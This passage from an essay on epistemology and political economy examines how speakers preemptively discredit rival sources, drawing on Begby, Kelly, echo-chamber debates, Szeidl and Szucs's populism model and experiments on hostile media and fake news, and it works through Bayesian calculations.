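Begby knows that this technique would be useful to manipulators, and he calls its exploitative use "epistemic grooming". But he also thinks honest speakers need it to guide people with limited time and knowledge through complicated evidence. For example, a geology teacher helps her pupils by warning them that they will see misleading photographs of human footprints beside dinosaur tracks.

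### Two experts and a coin

The philosopher Thomas Kelly replied in 2024 with a case that Butzer describes. Smith and Jones are equally expert but disagree, and each is ready to warn a listener about the other. A coin toss determines which of them she meets first.

Suppose each expert is right nine times in ten and the hearer initially gives a claim a probability of 0.50. Smith says the claim is true, which raises her probability to 0.90. Jones then says it is false, which should bring her back to 0.50, but if Smith's warning neutralizes Jones, she stays at 0.90. If she had heard Jones first, his warning would have neutralized Smith and left her at 0.10, even though both experts said the same things. Kelly thinks it is irrational to let the first speaker determine what she believes, and that a theory that makes so much depend on which expert lives nearer comes close to refuting itself.

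The case relies on the *commutativity of evidence*, the principle that what a person should believe depends on her total evidence and not on the order in which she acquired it. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (2025) notes that Bayes' rule has this property, although human minds are very sensitive to order. Some other rules for revising beliefs lack it. In *The Commutativity of Evidence*, Gardiner uses the principle to argue against the usual understanding of "conciliatory" views, according to which people should move towards the opinion of an equally competent person who disagrees. If someone with 0.80 confidence in a claim splits the difference with a peer at 0.40 and then with another at 0.20, she finishes at 0.40. In the reverse order, she finishes at 0.45.

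Begby agrees with Kelly about the coin toss but doubts the general principle. He has what he says is hardly more than a hunch that order may matter for *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about other evidence or its sources. Bayes' rule does not support the hunch, because it gives the same result in either order. In the town example, a "safe" report took the listener from 0.70 only to 0.66 if evidence about the payments had already cut her trust in the laboratory from 0.9 to 0.2. If she reads the report first, she falls to 0.33, but the evidence about the payments then brings her back to 0.66.

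This result fits another part of Begby's reply better. He says that timing alone doesn't make a warning work, since a speaker can also respond after the rival has spoken by asking, "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?" Butzer takes this to mean that Kelly puts too much weight on order. A defender of Begby could accept that order is irrelevant and hold that warnings work equally well before and after the rival speaks. The defender could also say that the coin toss is a special case, because a hearer who knows about the coin has a reason not to favour whoever came first.

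Begby holds that a warning works best in a different situation, where the hearer has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones. Without a warning, Jones would strike her as sincere and credible, and she might have to lower her confidence when he disagreed with Smith. Begby thinks Smith's warning removes that need.

### What a prediction of dissent is worth

Butzer imagines losing his phone and asking a stranger in the street for the time. He should believe her if she just says "2 PM", but trust her less if she adds that other people may tell him it is 4 PM, because she has then revealed a disagreement. Begby had anticipated such cases. He says they lack a plausible explanation of why others would be wrong or want to mislead, and that preemption works best where people already expect antagonism.

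So Butzer turns to abortion, a subject with plenty of antagonism. In 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had protected a right to abortion. In the example, an uninformed man asks the first passer-by what she thinks of the ruling. She replies that others will defend the court because *Roe* was wrongly decided, but that the court should have respected precedent. Her warning gives him no reason to discount the next person he asks. If that person does disagree with her, it would be absurd for him to trust her more because she predicted it. Because the abortion debate is so heated, he has, if anything, a reason to put less weight on a random stranger's view.

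If a professor of constitutional law gave the same warning, her listener could reasonably ignore a television pundit or someone at his local bar who disagreed with her. But he could have ignored them without the warning, because he already had reason to think she knew more than they did. He couldn't reasonably ignore an equally eminent scholar who disagreed. If she warns him that other constitutional lawyers will disagree, she is telling him that the experts are divided, which is a reason to be less sure of her answer. Butzer concludes that a warning has no force of its own, and that its apparent force comes from the audience's existing trust in the speaker. O'Reilly's audience discounts Obama because it trusts O'Reilly more. A viewer who trusted O'Reilly's fellow commentator Sean Hannity more than O'Reilly would not discount Hannity, whatever O'Reilly had predicted.

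A short calculation tests this in the situation that Begby thinks favours him most. Smith is right nine times in ten. The hearer knows nothing about Jones, so she thinks he is equally likely to be as reliable as Smith or to be guessing. She therefore expects him to be right seven times in ten on average. She gives Smith's claim a probability of 0.50 before he makes it and 0.90 afterwards.

| | After Smith's claim | After Smith's warning | After Jones disagrees |
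|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.90 | no warning | 0.79 |
| Warning makes her certain that Jones will disagree | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Warning makes her 90% sure that Jones will disagree | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Warning neutralizes Jones, as Begby proposes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Under Bayes' rule she finishes at 0.79 with or without the warning. Begby is right that an expected denial changes her confidence very little when it comes, but that is because she should already have lowered her confidence when she began to expect it. Kelly makes this objection too. A hearer who stays at 0.90 when Smith mentions Jones, and then dismisses Jones's denial because she expected it, has never counted his disagreement. This mistake is easy to make because Smith mentions Jones while making the claim, and the mention doesn't feel like evidence against it.

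The calculation assumes that Smith and Jones reached their views separately. But suppose Smith has heard and weighed Jones's case, and is right nine times in ten even on questions where she knows that Jones disagrees. The hearer should then stay at 0.90, because Smith's verdict already takes Jones's case into account and adjusting for his disagreement would count it twice. In that situation, it is useful to know that Smith has heard Jones out, and this is the strongest point in favor of Begby's argument. Butzer allows that a speaker may use a warning to present herself as having surveyed the whole field, but answers that knowing about a disagreement doesn't amount to expertise. That seems correct, but it doesn't address the case of a real expert who has weighed her rival's case.

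Such cases are probably less common than speakers suggest. Questions on which experts disagree tend to be hard, so Smith's record on them is likely to be worse than her record overall. Speakers also can't weigh a result that doesn't exist yet. The host made his broadcast a week before the laboratory published, so he could guess the result but couldn't examine the readings or ask how many taps the technicians had sampled. His listener would be wrong to assume that he had already taken the tests into account.

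### When the speaker gives a reason for distrust

In Begby's favoured case, Smith makes a prediction but also, as Begby describes it, lets the hearer know that Jones's testimony is unreliable. That is closer to source discrediting than to neutralization. Butzer says at the outset that he will discuss only neutralization, so his objection doesn't settle what a hearer should do with an actual accusation.

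An accusation can carry information that a prediction lacks. The listener would have learned the laboratory's view anyway by waiting for its report, but she would not have learned from the report that the water company decides which results the laboratory may publish. If the host tells her this and it is true, she knows something new about how well the report reflects the state of the water, and her beliefs about the water should differ from those of a listener who never heard it.

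But the first step of Begby's argument is weaker here. A listener who trusts the host about the water may have to trust his view of the evidence about it too. His charge, though, concerns the laboratory's finances, and he could be wrong about those even if he is right about the water. Butzer's law professor has earned trust on legal precedent. If she says that a colleague takes money from a lobby group, her knowledge of the constitution is no reason to believe her, although working near him might be. Begby could answer that nobody can assess evidence without assessing its sources, so trusting someone's view of the evidence includes trusting their view of the sources. That is true up to a point, but a listener has only as much reason to accept the charge as she has to think the speaker was in a position to find out.

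In *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey discusses the norm that a hearer should match her judgment of a speaker's credibility to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. Lackey objects to reading this as a duty to judge everyone, since a person walking down the street doesn't have to rate each stranger she overhears. But a listener who changes her mind about the laboratory's honesty after the host questions it is judging the laboratory's credibility, so by this norm she needs evidence about the laboratory. She also has to judge the host's own credibility on the subject.

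A speaker's warning about a laboratory is weak evidence if he would probably have said the same about an honest one. Suppose, in the case of Smith and Jones, that Smith now tells the hearer Jones is only guessing. If Smith says this about every rival who is about to disagree, it gives the hearer no information, and Jones's disagreement still lowers the hearer's confidence to 0.79. If Smith is four times as likely to say it about a guesser as about a competent rival, the hearer's confidence should end at 0.87. If Smith never says it about a competent rival, Jones's opinion is no evidence at all, and the hearer's confidence should stay at 0.90. It therefore helps to know whether a speaker has ever vouched for someone who disagreed with him. If a host has called every critic a hireling for twenty years, his accusations are almost uninformative, even when one of them happens to be right.

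The charge must also bear on whether the rival would have said the same thing if the facts had been different. Begby's example of "he would say that, wouldn't he?" involves a known socialist, whose opinion should surprise nobody. He might well support a tax rise whether or not it was a good idea, so the retort may justify discounting his support, but it gives no reason to doubt his report that the meeting started at six.

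A listener who can't judge the host's honesty can sometimes check the charge itself. If he names a contract and says where the council filed it, she can look it up, and his own reliability hardly matters. Even a passer-by could give her a good reason to distrust the laboratory this way. When the charge is only that "they are all paid", she has nothing to check, so she again has to decide how far to trust the host.

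### Whether people in echo chambers are reasoning badly

A member of an echo chamber may have heard such charges against outsiders for years from everyone she trusts. Philosophers disagree about whether her reasoning goes wrong and, if so, where. Nguyen compares discrediting outsiders to accounts of cult indoctrination, because it leaves members overly dependent on approved insiders.

Begby (2022) defends members of echo chambers in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*. He argues that if disagreement from a competent person is a reason to be less confident, agreement should be a reason to be more confident. For example, someone who does a long division for the first time in years and then watches a respected tutor use the same method on a different problem should become more confident in her answer. People who talk mostly to those who agree with them become more certain in the same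 way. They also can't check most of the information, noise and deliberate falsehood around them, or withdraw from it, so they need some policy about whom to trust. In a hostile setting, he argues, building an echo chamber may be part of a person's best defence against deception.

Begby argues that observers shouldn't infer irrationality from the pattern of belief alone, though he doesn't claim that everyone in an echo chamber is rational. He also allows that justified beliefs can be false. In *Prejudiced Belief*, he points out that most past scientific theories were false, but says this doesn't show that the scientists who held them lacked good evidence at the time.

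Levy (2021), in *Echoes of covid misinformation*, applies a similar defence to the pandemic, when Americans split along party lines over masks and vaccines. He distinguishes reasoning that reliably leads to the truth from reasoning that responds properly to the evidence a person has. A detective whose evidence points strongly to the butler should conclude that the butler did it, even if someone has framed him. People reasonably prefer testimony from those who seem competent and well disposed towards them. Levy thinks shared politics can be a sign of both, partly because people with the same values tend to assess politically charged facts in the same way. A conservative who hears official health advice from a network that treats it with contempt also gets a reason to discount it. On Levy's view, she is reasoning well from misleading evidence about whom to trust. He would improve that evidence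 rather than change how she reasons.

The strongest reply is that taking in good evidence is part of reasoning well. Simion, in *Resistance to Evidence*, argues that people have a duty to update on evidence that is available and undefeated, meaning they have no good reason to set it aside. In *Resistance to evidence and the duty to believe*, she describes resistance as a malfunction in a person's inputs, in which she fails to take up facts that she is in a position to know and that make a claim more probable. If Simion is right, "good reasoning from poor inputs" may be no defence for someone who ignored better evidence that was available.

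Begby and Levy answer that the duty covers only undefeated evidence, and a listener who thinks that the laboratory is on the payroll has a defeater for its report. But the defeater excuses her only if she had good grounds for believing the charge. If reliable-seeming people told her about the payments and she had no sign that they were wrong, she is in the position of the framed detective. If she accepted the charge on the word of a man who says the same about all his critics, she made her mistake before the laboratory published anything, and careful reasoning afterwards doesn't correct it.

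Levy also concedes that belief formation in echo chambers can't always track the truth, because the same process leads one group to believe a claim and another to deny it. This concession can be used against him, because a member of an echo chamber can notice the same thing. She thinks her opponents have gone badly wrong by trusting their own side and dismissing hers, which gives her some reason to doubt the beliefs she formed in the same way. She need not conclude that the two sides are equally reliable, because one may have a much better record on matters that anyone can check. But she has a reason to look at the record, and shared politics is a poor substitute for it on a question such as whether a vaccine kills more people than the disease.

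How much blame she deserves then depends on how hard it would be for her to check. Someone who grew up in a closed sect, where every adult she knew gave the same account of outsiders, may have had no way to test that account. The radio host's listener lives in a town with a council office and a water bill that names the supplier. If she could find out in an afternoon who pays for the tests, but has repeated the accusation for years without doing so, she has a much weaker excuse.

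## Why speakers attack rival sources, and what limits them

The radio host has his listener's attention for perhaps an hour a day. The rest of the time she can read the newspaper, see her doctor or look up the laboratory's results, and he isn't there to respond. If the laboratory makes ten points against him, he has to prepare ten answers in advance, and she has to understand and remember them all. If he persuades her that the laboratory is paid to say what it says, she only has to remember that, and it gives her a reason to dismiss even points he never thought of or couldn't have answered.

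Honest speakers also save effort by attacking the source. A doctor with ten minutes for a patient can't go through every claim on a quack's website, so she tells him who profits from the remedies it sells. But the attack helps a speaker who would lose on the facts more, because he has no good answers to give instead.

### A politician who expects criticism

Szeidl and Szucs (2025), in *A Model of Populism as a Conspiracy Theory*, study this incentive in a game between a politician, an intellectual elite and the voters. *The Political Economy of Alternative Realities* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2024), a working-paper version of the article, describes the game in detail. The politician is either good or bad, where "good" means competent, honest or anything else that nearly everyone wants. He knows which he is, but the voters don't. The elite consists of many small news outlets, and each voter follows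 one of them.

The politician moves first and can pay to spread a story that the elite is conspiring against him because it dislikes his ideology. Sometimes he gets no chance to spread it, so his silence doesn't prove that he is good. The outlets see whether he has told the story, receive usually correct evidence about him, and publish a verdict. The voters then form an opinion of him, and he wants that opinion to be as high as possible.

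Szeidl and Szucs assume that the story about the news outlets is false. In their model, each outlet is too small to affect the election, so it gains nothing by lying and reports what it found. In the story, the outlets act together to remove the politician even if he is good, so they always criticise him.

Some voters are receptive: once they hear the story, they give it some probability, although it deserves none. The others follow politics too loosely to notice the story and rely on their outlet's verdict. In the main version of the model, receptive voters are a minority. The story makes sense only if the other voters exist, because conspirators would have no reason to lie if nobody believed them.

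A good politician doesn't spread the conspiracy story, because he expects praise. A bad one spreads it whenever he can, provided he gains more than he gives up. In the world the story describes, however, even a good politician would have to tell it to defend himself. If only bad politicians would tell it in that world, receptive voters would take the accusation itself as proof that the accuser was bad.

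### Why criticism can raise support

Suppose all voters start with a credence of 0.50 that the politician is good. A receptive voter who hears the story gives the story a probability of 0.20, and honest outlets reach the right verdict 95% of the time. These figures are only meant to illustrate each step of the argument.

The receptive voter starts with four possibilities: the outlets are honest and the politician is good (0.40), the outlets are honest and the politician is bad (0.40), there is a conspiracy against a good politician (0.10), or there is a conspiracy against a bad one (0.10). The voter rules out the first because a good politician facing honest outlets would not have told the story. The other three add up to 0.60, and the politician is good in only 0.10 of that, so the voter's credence that the politician is good is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.167.

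If the outlets then criticise the politician, the voter will think the conspiracy slightly more likely, because conspirators always criticise, while honest outlets sometimes praise a bad politician by mistake. If the outlets praised the politician, the voter would know they were honest, but would still conclude that the politician is bad, because only a bad politician tells the conspiracy story.

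| Credence that the politician is good | Receptive voter | Unreceptive voter |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the politician tells the story | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| If the outlets then criticise him | 0.172 | 0.05 |
| If the outlets then praise him | 0 | 0.95 |

Criticism therefore raises the politician's standing with receptive voters, much as a denial could confirm the host's charge in the earlier arithmetic, but only by about half a percentage point. The receptive voter was already 97% sure that criticism would come, so it can't change his mind much. The rise shrinks as the outlets become more accurate. Under Szeidl and Szucs's formula, the receptive voter also never ends up thinking better of the politician than he did at the start. The politician is mainly paying for protection, since criticism leaves the receptive voter at 0.17 and the unreceptive one at 0.05.

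The receptive voter's belief in the conspiracy also grows, from 0.20 to 0.33 when he considers that the politician told the story, and to 0.34 after the criticism. The first increase involves a mistake, because he treats the telling of the story as fresh evidence for the conspiracy. He ignores that he began to take the conspiracy seriously only because he heard the story, and that in reality only bad politicians tell it.

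Szeidl and Szucs apply the model to Donald Trump, Viktor Orbán and Benjamin Netanyahu, who have each blamed criticism on an ideologically hostile elite. They cite a June 2023 poll of 488 Republicans who intended to vote in the party's primaries, in which 41% said an indictment over classified documents would make them more likely to support Trump and 4% said it would make them less likely. Respondents may have answered to show loyalty, so Szeidl and Szucs also looked at donations after eleven scandals involving Republican candidates for the House of Representatives between 2017 and 2022. The share of a candidate's donations that came from Trump donors, normally 6.5%, rose by 7.5 percentage points. Trump donors gave about $20,000 more per quarter, while donations from other Republican donors didn't change significantly.

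These donations are better evidence than the poll, although eleven scandals is a small number. Szeidl and Szucs checked whether donors were responding to a closer race, and found no similar rise when redistricting made elections more competitive. But a donor might also send money because an ally is in trouble, without thinking him any more honest. Szeidl and Szucs also mention that voters may take criticism as a sign that the politician really does oppose the elite, though they leave this out of the model for simplicity. Such a sign seems more likely to cause a large rise in support than the small change in the table.

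If criticism helps a politician with the voters he most needs, he has a reason to provoke it. Szeidl and Szucs show that he may choose policies he knows are harmful so that experts will condemn them. This requires him to care more about receptive voters than the imagined conspirators do, for instance because he has to win a primary. As evidence, they report that during the Covid pandemic Republican governors introduced indoor mask mandates 12 percentage points less often than Democratic governors, after adjusting for the severity of the epidemic. Republican governors were also 21 points less likely to get vaccinated in public, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.115). Szeidl and Szucs think it implausible that the governors were simply doing what their voters wanted, but say they can't rule it out.

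### Which politicians gain most

A bad politician gains from the story because it discredits the criticism he expects, while a good one would hurt himself by discrediting the praise he expects. But a bad politician gains little if the public already thinks badly of him, because voters find it easy to believe that his critics are right.

With the same figures as before, suppose voters start with a credence of 0.80 that a politician is good. After the story and the criticism, their credence falls to 0.45 if they are receptive to the story and 0.17 if they are not. If they start at 0.20, it falls to 0.05 and 0.01. The story is therefore most useful to a politician who is worse than people think, and it becomes less useful as he loses popularity.

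The politician also needs a plausible reason for the elite to lie about him. If the elite would gladly keep him in office as long as he was good, voters have no reason to think it would attack a good politician, and in the model nobody spreads the story. Szeidl and Szucs use this to explain why President Richard Nixon lost support among Republicans after Watergate, and why New York Mayor Eric Adams lost support among Democrats after his indictment in 2024. Each belonged to what was then the party of more educated voters, so few people would have believed that the intellectual elite was persecuting him for his views. Both cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because they were chosen after the fact.

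### Why the story becomes a conspiracy

The politician could tell a simpler story, that journalists lie but don't work together. That is enough to dismiss a hostile editorial, which takes almost no effort to write. An indictment or a film of crowded hospital wards would take a lot of effort to fake, and voters will ask why anyone would go to the trouble.

Suppose there are 20 outlets. One that acts alone can change only its own audience's opinion, so even if it turned all of them completely against the politician, it would lower the average voter's credence that he is good by 0.05. It wouldn't pay a price higher than that for fake evidence. If all 20 act together, each outlet's contribution brings the benefit of the other 19 as well. With 30% of voters receptive, Szeidl and Szucs's result is that simple lying can explain away evidence that costs each outlet less than 0.02 on this scale to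 fake. A conspiracy works for evidence that costs between 0.05 and 0.40. Above a cost of 1, neither story works and the politician gives up on both. (The ranges in between have more complicated solutions.)

Better evidence may therefore not change receptive voters' minds, because the politician can respond with a larger accusation. Likewise, if the laboratory answers the host's charge of bias by inviting three universities to repeat its tests, he can say that the company pays the universities. Distrust also spreads to other subjects. Voters who believe that an elite is powerful enough to fabricate an indictment have a reason to think it could fabricate climate research too, and so to doubt scientists whom the politician never mentioned.

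Szeidl and Szucs acknowledge that they have no evidence for the prediction that stronger evidence produces more conspiratorial stories. The prediction also depends on the generous assumption that receptive voters give the conspiracy the same initial probability as the simpler story, even though it is harder for the politician to spread. As the arithmetic for the town showed, they should give it a lower probability, because more things have to be true at once. If they did, and the politician kept enlarging the conspiracy, the loss of credibility would eventually outweigh the story's added power.

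### What depends on believing something false

All these results require receptive voters to think the politician's story might be true, when it has no chance of being true. Otherwise, the accusation backfires. In the supplemental appendix to their published article, Szeidl and Szucs (2025) add a group of voters who notice the story but don't believe it. These voters conclude that the politician is bad, since in reality only bad politicians tell it.

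Once receptive voters take the story seriously, they follow Bayes' rule, except that they are mistaken about where their belief came from. The model therefore explains how a false belief helps a politician better than it explains why people accept it. The appendix partly explains why they do, by letting voters choose how strongly to believe the story. They enjoy thinking well of a politician who is likely to win, but believing the story can lead them to make bad private decisions, such as refusing a vaccine.

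The model also cannot show whether a real politician's accusation is false, because Szeidl and Szucs assume that it is. *Propaganda, Conspiracy Theories, and Accountability in Fragile Democracies* (2019) instead models an incumbent who may be an aspiring autocrat in control of the mainstream outlets. Alternative outlets can help voters recognise him and remove him from office, but malicious ones can mislead voters with false conspiracy theories. A voter in such a country who ignored every attack on the mainstream media would be making a serious mistake.

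### When the second speaker can only confuse matters

A speaker can gain by weakening a rival's evidence even when nobody in the audience holds a false belief. *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) shows this with a model in which two speakers, an accuser and a respondent, disagree about how serious a matter is. Each citizen supports the accuser if the matter seems serious enough to meet their personal threshold. The accuser goes first and decides how much evidence to reveal.

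Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk compare two kinds of reply to an accuser. In a constructive debate, the respondent can add evidence but can't hide what the accuser has revealed. In a toxic debate, he can only obscure the accuser's evidence, so citizens get a blurred version of it. They know how much he has blurred it and allow for that correctly. Both speakers choose their strategies before they know what the evidence will show, much as a campaign books its experts and writes its scripts in advance.

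If one speaker's gain is always the other's loss, the public learns the whole truth from a constructive debate and nothing from a toxic one. In a constructive debate, either speaker can reveal everything. If a partial account serves one speaker better than the full truth, it serves the other worse, so the other reveals the rest. In a toxic debate, either speaker can keep the public from learning anything. The accuser can do this by presenting no evidence, and the respondent by blurring whatever evidence the accuser presents. A partial account that helps one speaker would leave the other worse off than no information, so the other prevents it.

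This holds whatever the citizens believed beforehand, and neither speaker gains from going first or second. The accuser can't make up for the blurring by revealing more if the respondent can blur everything he reveals.

The results are less extreme when the speakers' interests are not exactly opposed. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk associate democracies with the case where a minority party gains more from extra support than a majority party loses by giving it up. The audience then still learns nothing from a toxic debate, but usually learns at least part of the truth from a constructive one. They associate authoritarian regimes with the reverse case, where a ruling party gains more by crushing a small opposition than the opposition loses. The audience then learns the whole truth from a constructive debate, which they suggest may be why such regimes try to discredit or silence their opponents.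 More generally, a toxic debate can't leave the audience better informed than a constructive one. The audience learns the whole truth from a toxic debate only if both speakers want that, and learns nothing from a constructive debate only if both prefer silence.

"Toxic" has a narrower meaning in the model than in ordinary speech. The citizens already know how reliable each speaker's evidence is, so exposing a paid laboratory couldn't help them. In the town, a true report about the payments would give the listener new information about how to read the tests, so it would count as constructive. The model also lets the respondent wipe out all the accuser's evidence without penalty, which real attacks rarely do. Even after the host had cut the listener's trust in the laboratory to 0.2, the laboratory's report still lowered her credence a little.

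Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk don't conclude that governments should ban toxic arguments, because they see no obvious person or committee to decide which arguments are toxic. They hope competition will favour platforms with good moderators, and give the audio network Clubhouse as an example, though they concede its popularity was brief.

### Keeping the audience

The politician in these models wants the public to reach a particular conclusion, but a broadcaster may care more about whether people tune in again. The host could attack the newspaper without caring about the water, because a listener who distrusts the newspaper has fewer places to get her news.

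Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's 2008 book *Echo Chamber* covers Rush Limbaugh's radio programme, Fox News and the opinion pages of the Wall Street Journal. It describes these conservative outlets as a protected space that amplifies its own messages and shields them from rebuttal. Limbaugh's attacks on the "mainstream media" could both protect his political claims and give his listeners a reason to rely on him for an account of what other outlets had reported. It is hard to tell from the broadcasts which purpose came first, since the same words would serve either.

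An early version of the populism model connects the two. Szeidl and Szucs (2022) argue that a politician who discredits the elite creates demand for outlets outside it, such as Fox News. In the model, those outlets then spread misinformation that supports the politician's story, because they would lose audience if people began to trust the elite again. Neither side has to direct the other. This prediction isn't among the eight main ones in the 2024 version, and the evidence about donors and indictments doesn't test it.

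Competition for listeners also helps explain why an outlet might attack a whole category of rivals instead of one. If the host discredits the local newspaper, its former readers may go to a television station or another talk show, so his competitors share the benefit of an attack that he alone made. Discrediting "the media" removes most of the alternatives at once. He then has to convince listeners that he is an exception, and calling himself an outsider is an easy way to do that.

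The two motives should sometimes lead to different behaviour. A campaigner has no reason to attack a source that agrees with him, but a broadcaster does if that source competes for his listeners. If the host spends as much time disparaging a rival host who also thinks the water is bad as he does disparaging the laboratory, he is probably trying to keep his audience. Companies that make chatbots can have this motive as well. An honest broadcaster may want to keep listeners too, so the motive alone doesn't show that his criticism of a rival is wrong.

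### What makes an attack fail

Listeners can dismiss an attacker, as well as his target, with the retort "he would say that, wouldn't he?" When a speaker plainly wants to persuade them, they may assume he would have used a stronger argument if he had one, so a weak argument can move them away from his view. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. For example, jurors may become less sure of a defendant's guilt after hearing a prosecutor call a single witness with circumstantial evidence.

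Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wanted a judge to think the sticks averaged more than five inches, the other wanted the judge to think they averaged less, and each could reveal one stick. The 723 participants first said which sticks they expected each contestant to show, then acted as the judge.

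About two-thirds of the participants expected a contestant to start with the strongest evidence available. When the contestant who wanted a long average showed them a six-inch stick, it counted against him. Their average judgment was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favoured the contestant. The other third didn't necessarily expect the strongest stick first. Their average was 50.1, so the weak evidence neither hurt nor helped him.

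The host's vague charge that the laboratory is paid could backfire in the same way. Suppose a listener's trust in the laboratory is 0.9. She thinks that if the laboratory were paid, the host would have a 60% chance of finding a document to prove it, and would make the vague charge if he found none. If the laboratory were honest, she thinks he would make the vague charge 95% of the time. Hearing the vague charge should then raise her trust to 0.96.

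That depends on her seeing him as an advocate who uses his best material. In the experiment, Barnett and colleagues told participants what each contestant wanted, and the contestants couldn't fake a stick. A loyal listener may think of the host as a friend passing on what he has heard, in which case she wouldn't conclude anything from the missing document. The effect probably protects people already wary of him better than it protects his regular audience.

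An attack can also lose the speaker support among people who notice it and aren't persuaded. In Szeidl and Szucs's main model, the speaker avoids this loss because voters who don't accept the story never notice it. They defend this assumption with an April 2024 survey in which 42% of Americans said they weren't following news about that year's election closely. The assumption is less plausible for a broadcast that the whole town is talking about.

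The politician's story also becomes harder to sustain if most voters believe it, because the conspirators would then do better to praise him, which would disprove it. Szeidl and Szucs find that the story then has to become more complicated, with conspirators who sometimes tell the truth to confuse people. This lets believers explain any verdict, but they also have to accept a stranger account of the elite's motives.

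A speaker who has taught people to distrust evidence may later need them to trust other evidence. In *Political Elites and the 'War on Truth'*, political elites spread mistrust when the evidence is unfavorable to them, for example during a scandal. Voters who no longer know what to believe stop pressing for change, which protects the status quo. But the same voters may not support a change that the elites want later. The host would face this problem if the laboratory found a real leak next year and he needed his listeners to believe the result.

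The host's rivals can also attack him. Suppose the listener had put the chance of contamination at 0.10 before the broadcast, and the host's word raised it to 0.70. If the laboratory then persuades her that he invents scares, but she still doesn't trust the laboratory, she should go back to 0.10. Mutual distrust therefore helps whichever side her earlier opinion favoured, here the laboratory. Trading attacks is riskier for a host making an alarming claim that few people believed beforehand than for a company defending the usual view that tap water is safe.

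The laboratory risks looking like one more party to a quarrel if it accuses the host in return without evidence. It would do better to follow Newman, who supported his charge against Kingsley with quotations that readers could check. A list of the host's past scares, with dates and what tests later found, would give the listener a reason to discount him that doesn't depend on her trusting the laboratory.

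## Why listeners trust sources that agree with them

A listener who accepts the host's charge against the laboratory may have weighed it fairly, or she may have wanted a reason to keep believing him. In the second case her trust is motivated, meaning that she judges a source more reliable than her evidence warrants because she wants its message to be true. Motivated trust is hard to detect because people without that wish also have good reason to trust sources that agree with them.

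### Agreement as a sign of reliability

Suppose an unfamiliar laboratory tests a town's water. A listener thinks it equally likely to be a good laboratory, which is right 90% of the time, or a bad one that guesses. If she believes there is an 80% chance that the water is contaminated and the laboratory reports contamination, she should raise her estimate that the laboratory is good from 50% to 60%. If it reports that the water is safe, she should lower that estimate to 34%. A neighbour who believes there is a 20% chance of contamination should do the reverse. Each of them trusts the laboratory about 25 percentage points more when it agrees with them, even if neither has a preference about the result.

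Hörner and Onuchic (2026) model a judge of this kind in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*. She hears two speakers, an expert and a bluffer, and wants only to pick the expert. She has some rough knowledge and rejects any speaker who contradicts it. For example, someone who knows that Roman numerals had no zero can catch a fake historian who gets this wrong. The more precise the judge's knowledge, the more often she can tell the two apart. The model assumes that her knowledge is always correct within a known margin, but a listener whose only information about the water came from the host would be checking the laboratory's claims against what he had told her.

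Comparing two people's reactions to the same report can't show that either of them is biased. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* makes the general point that for anyone whose wishes affect their beliefs, there is a possible unbiased person who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. In a simple case, the listener's evidence supports a credence of 0.50, but wanting the host to be right doubles her odds. She will always agree with an unbiased person who started at 0.67. If they both trust the laboratory at 0.9 and it says "safe", they both end at 0.29.

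### The hostile media effect

The same difficulty applies to the hostile media effect, a famous finding about how partisans see the news. In 1985 the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported an experiment in which students watched American television coverage of the 1982 massacre in Beirut's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. Pro-Israeli students thought the coverage was biased against Israel, while pro-Arab students thought it was biased in Israel's favour.

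The two groups can't both have been right, but neither was necessarily engaging in wishful thinking. If each side sincerely believes that four-fifths of the relevant facts support it, both will think that journalists who give the sides equal space have left out much of the truth. We can't tell from the students' opinions of the coverage how each side formed its belief about the facts.

A later result is harder to explain this way. Song, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, describe a 2017 study by Gunther and others that varied both the outlet and how favourable its content was. When people considered the outlet hostile, favourable content did little to improve their trust, while unfavourable content deepened their distrust. With a friendly outlet, the pattern reversed. An unbiased reader should usually trust an outlet more when it reports something against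 its supposed slant, just as the listener should trust a supposedly paid laboratory that reports contamination. But she could reasonably not do so if she expected the outlet to print a few fair stories for appearances, so even this pattern can be explained without bias.

In June 2023, Song and colleagues showed 801 people in Spain and 800 in the UK short news items based on false stories, with nothing to suggest which newspaper they came from. One story claimed that electric cars emit harmful radiation and another that the Covid vaccine had created a new blood type. Readers' political ideology still affected how much they trusted the items, so politics evidently affects what people believe even when there is no familiar outlet to resent. But readers of different ideologies also start with different beliefs about vaccines and electric cars, so the experiment can't show whether what readers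 wanted to be true played any part.

### A message with no information about its source

Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem by fitting each message to its recipient's beliefs. In one question, he told subjects that the United States had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked them for the figure in 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. Each subject gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of their beliefs. Accurate guesses earned points that improved their chance of a $10 bonus.

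The subject then saw a message saying that the answer was greater than, or less than, her own guess. The message came from either True News, which always told the truth, or Fake News, which always lied. The source was chosen at random, and she didn't know which it was. She had to state the chance that it was True News, from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10, and again earned points for accuracy.

Suppose she guessed 50. The two sources would then send these messages:

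| | If the answer is above 50 | If the answer is below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| True News | "greater than 50" | "less than 50" |
| Fake News | "less than 50" | "greater than 50" |

If she reads "greater than 50", either True News sent it and the answer is above 50, or Fake News sent it and the answer is below 50. By choosing 50 as her guess, she has said that she considers the answer equally likely to be above or below it. If *p* is the chance she gave to True News before reading the message, Bayes' rule gives

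(½ × *p*) / (½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*)) = *p*.

The message has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave her opinion of the source unchanged. "Less than 50" should do the same.

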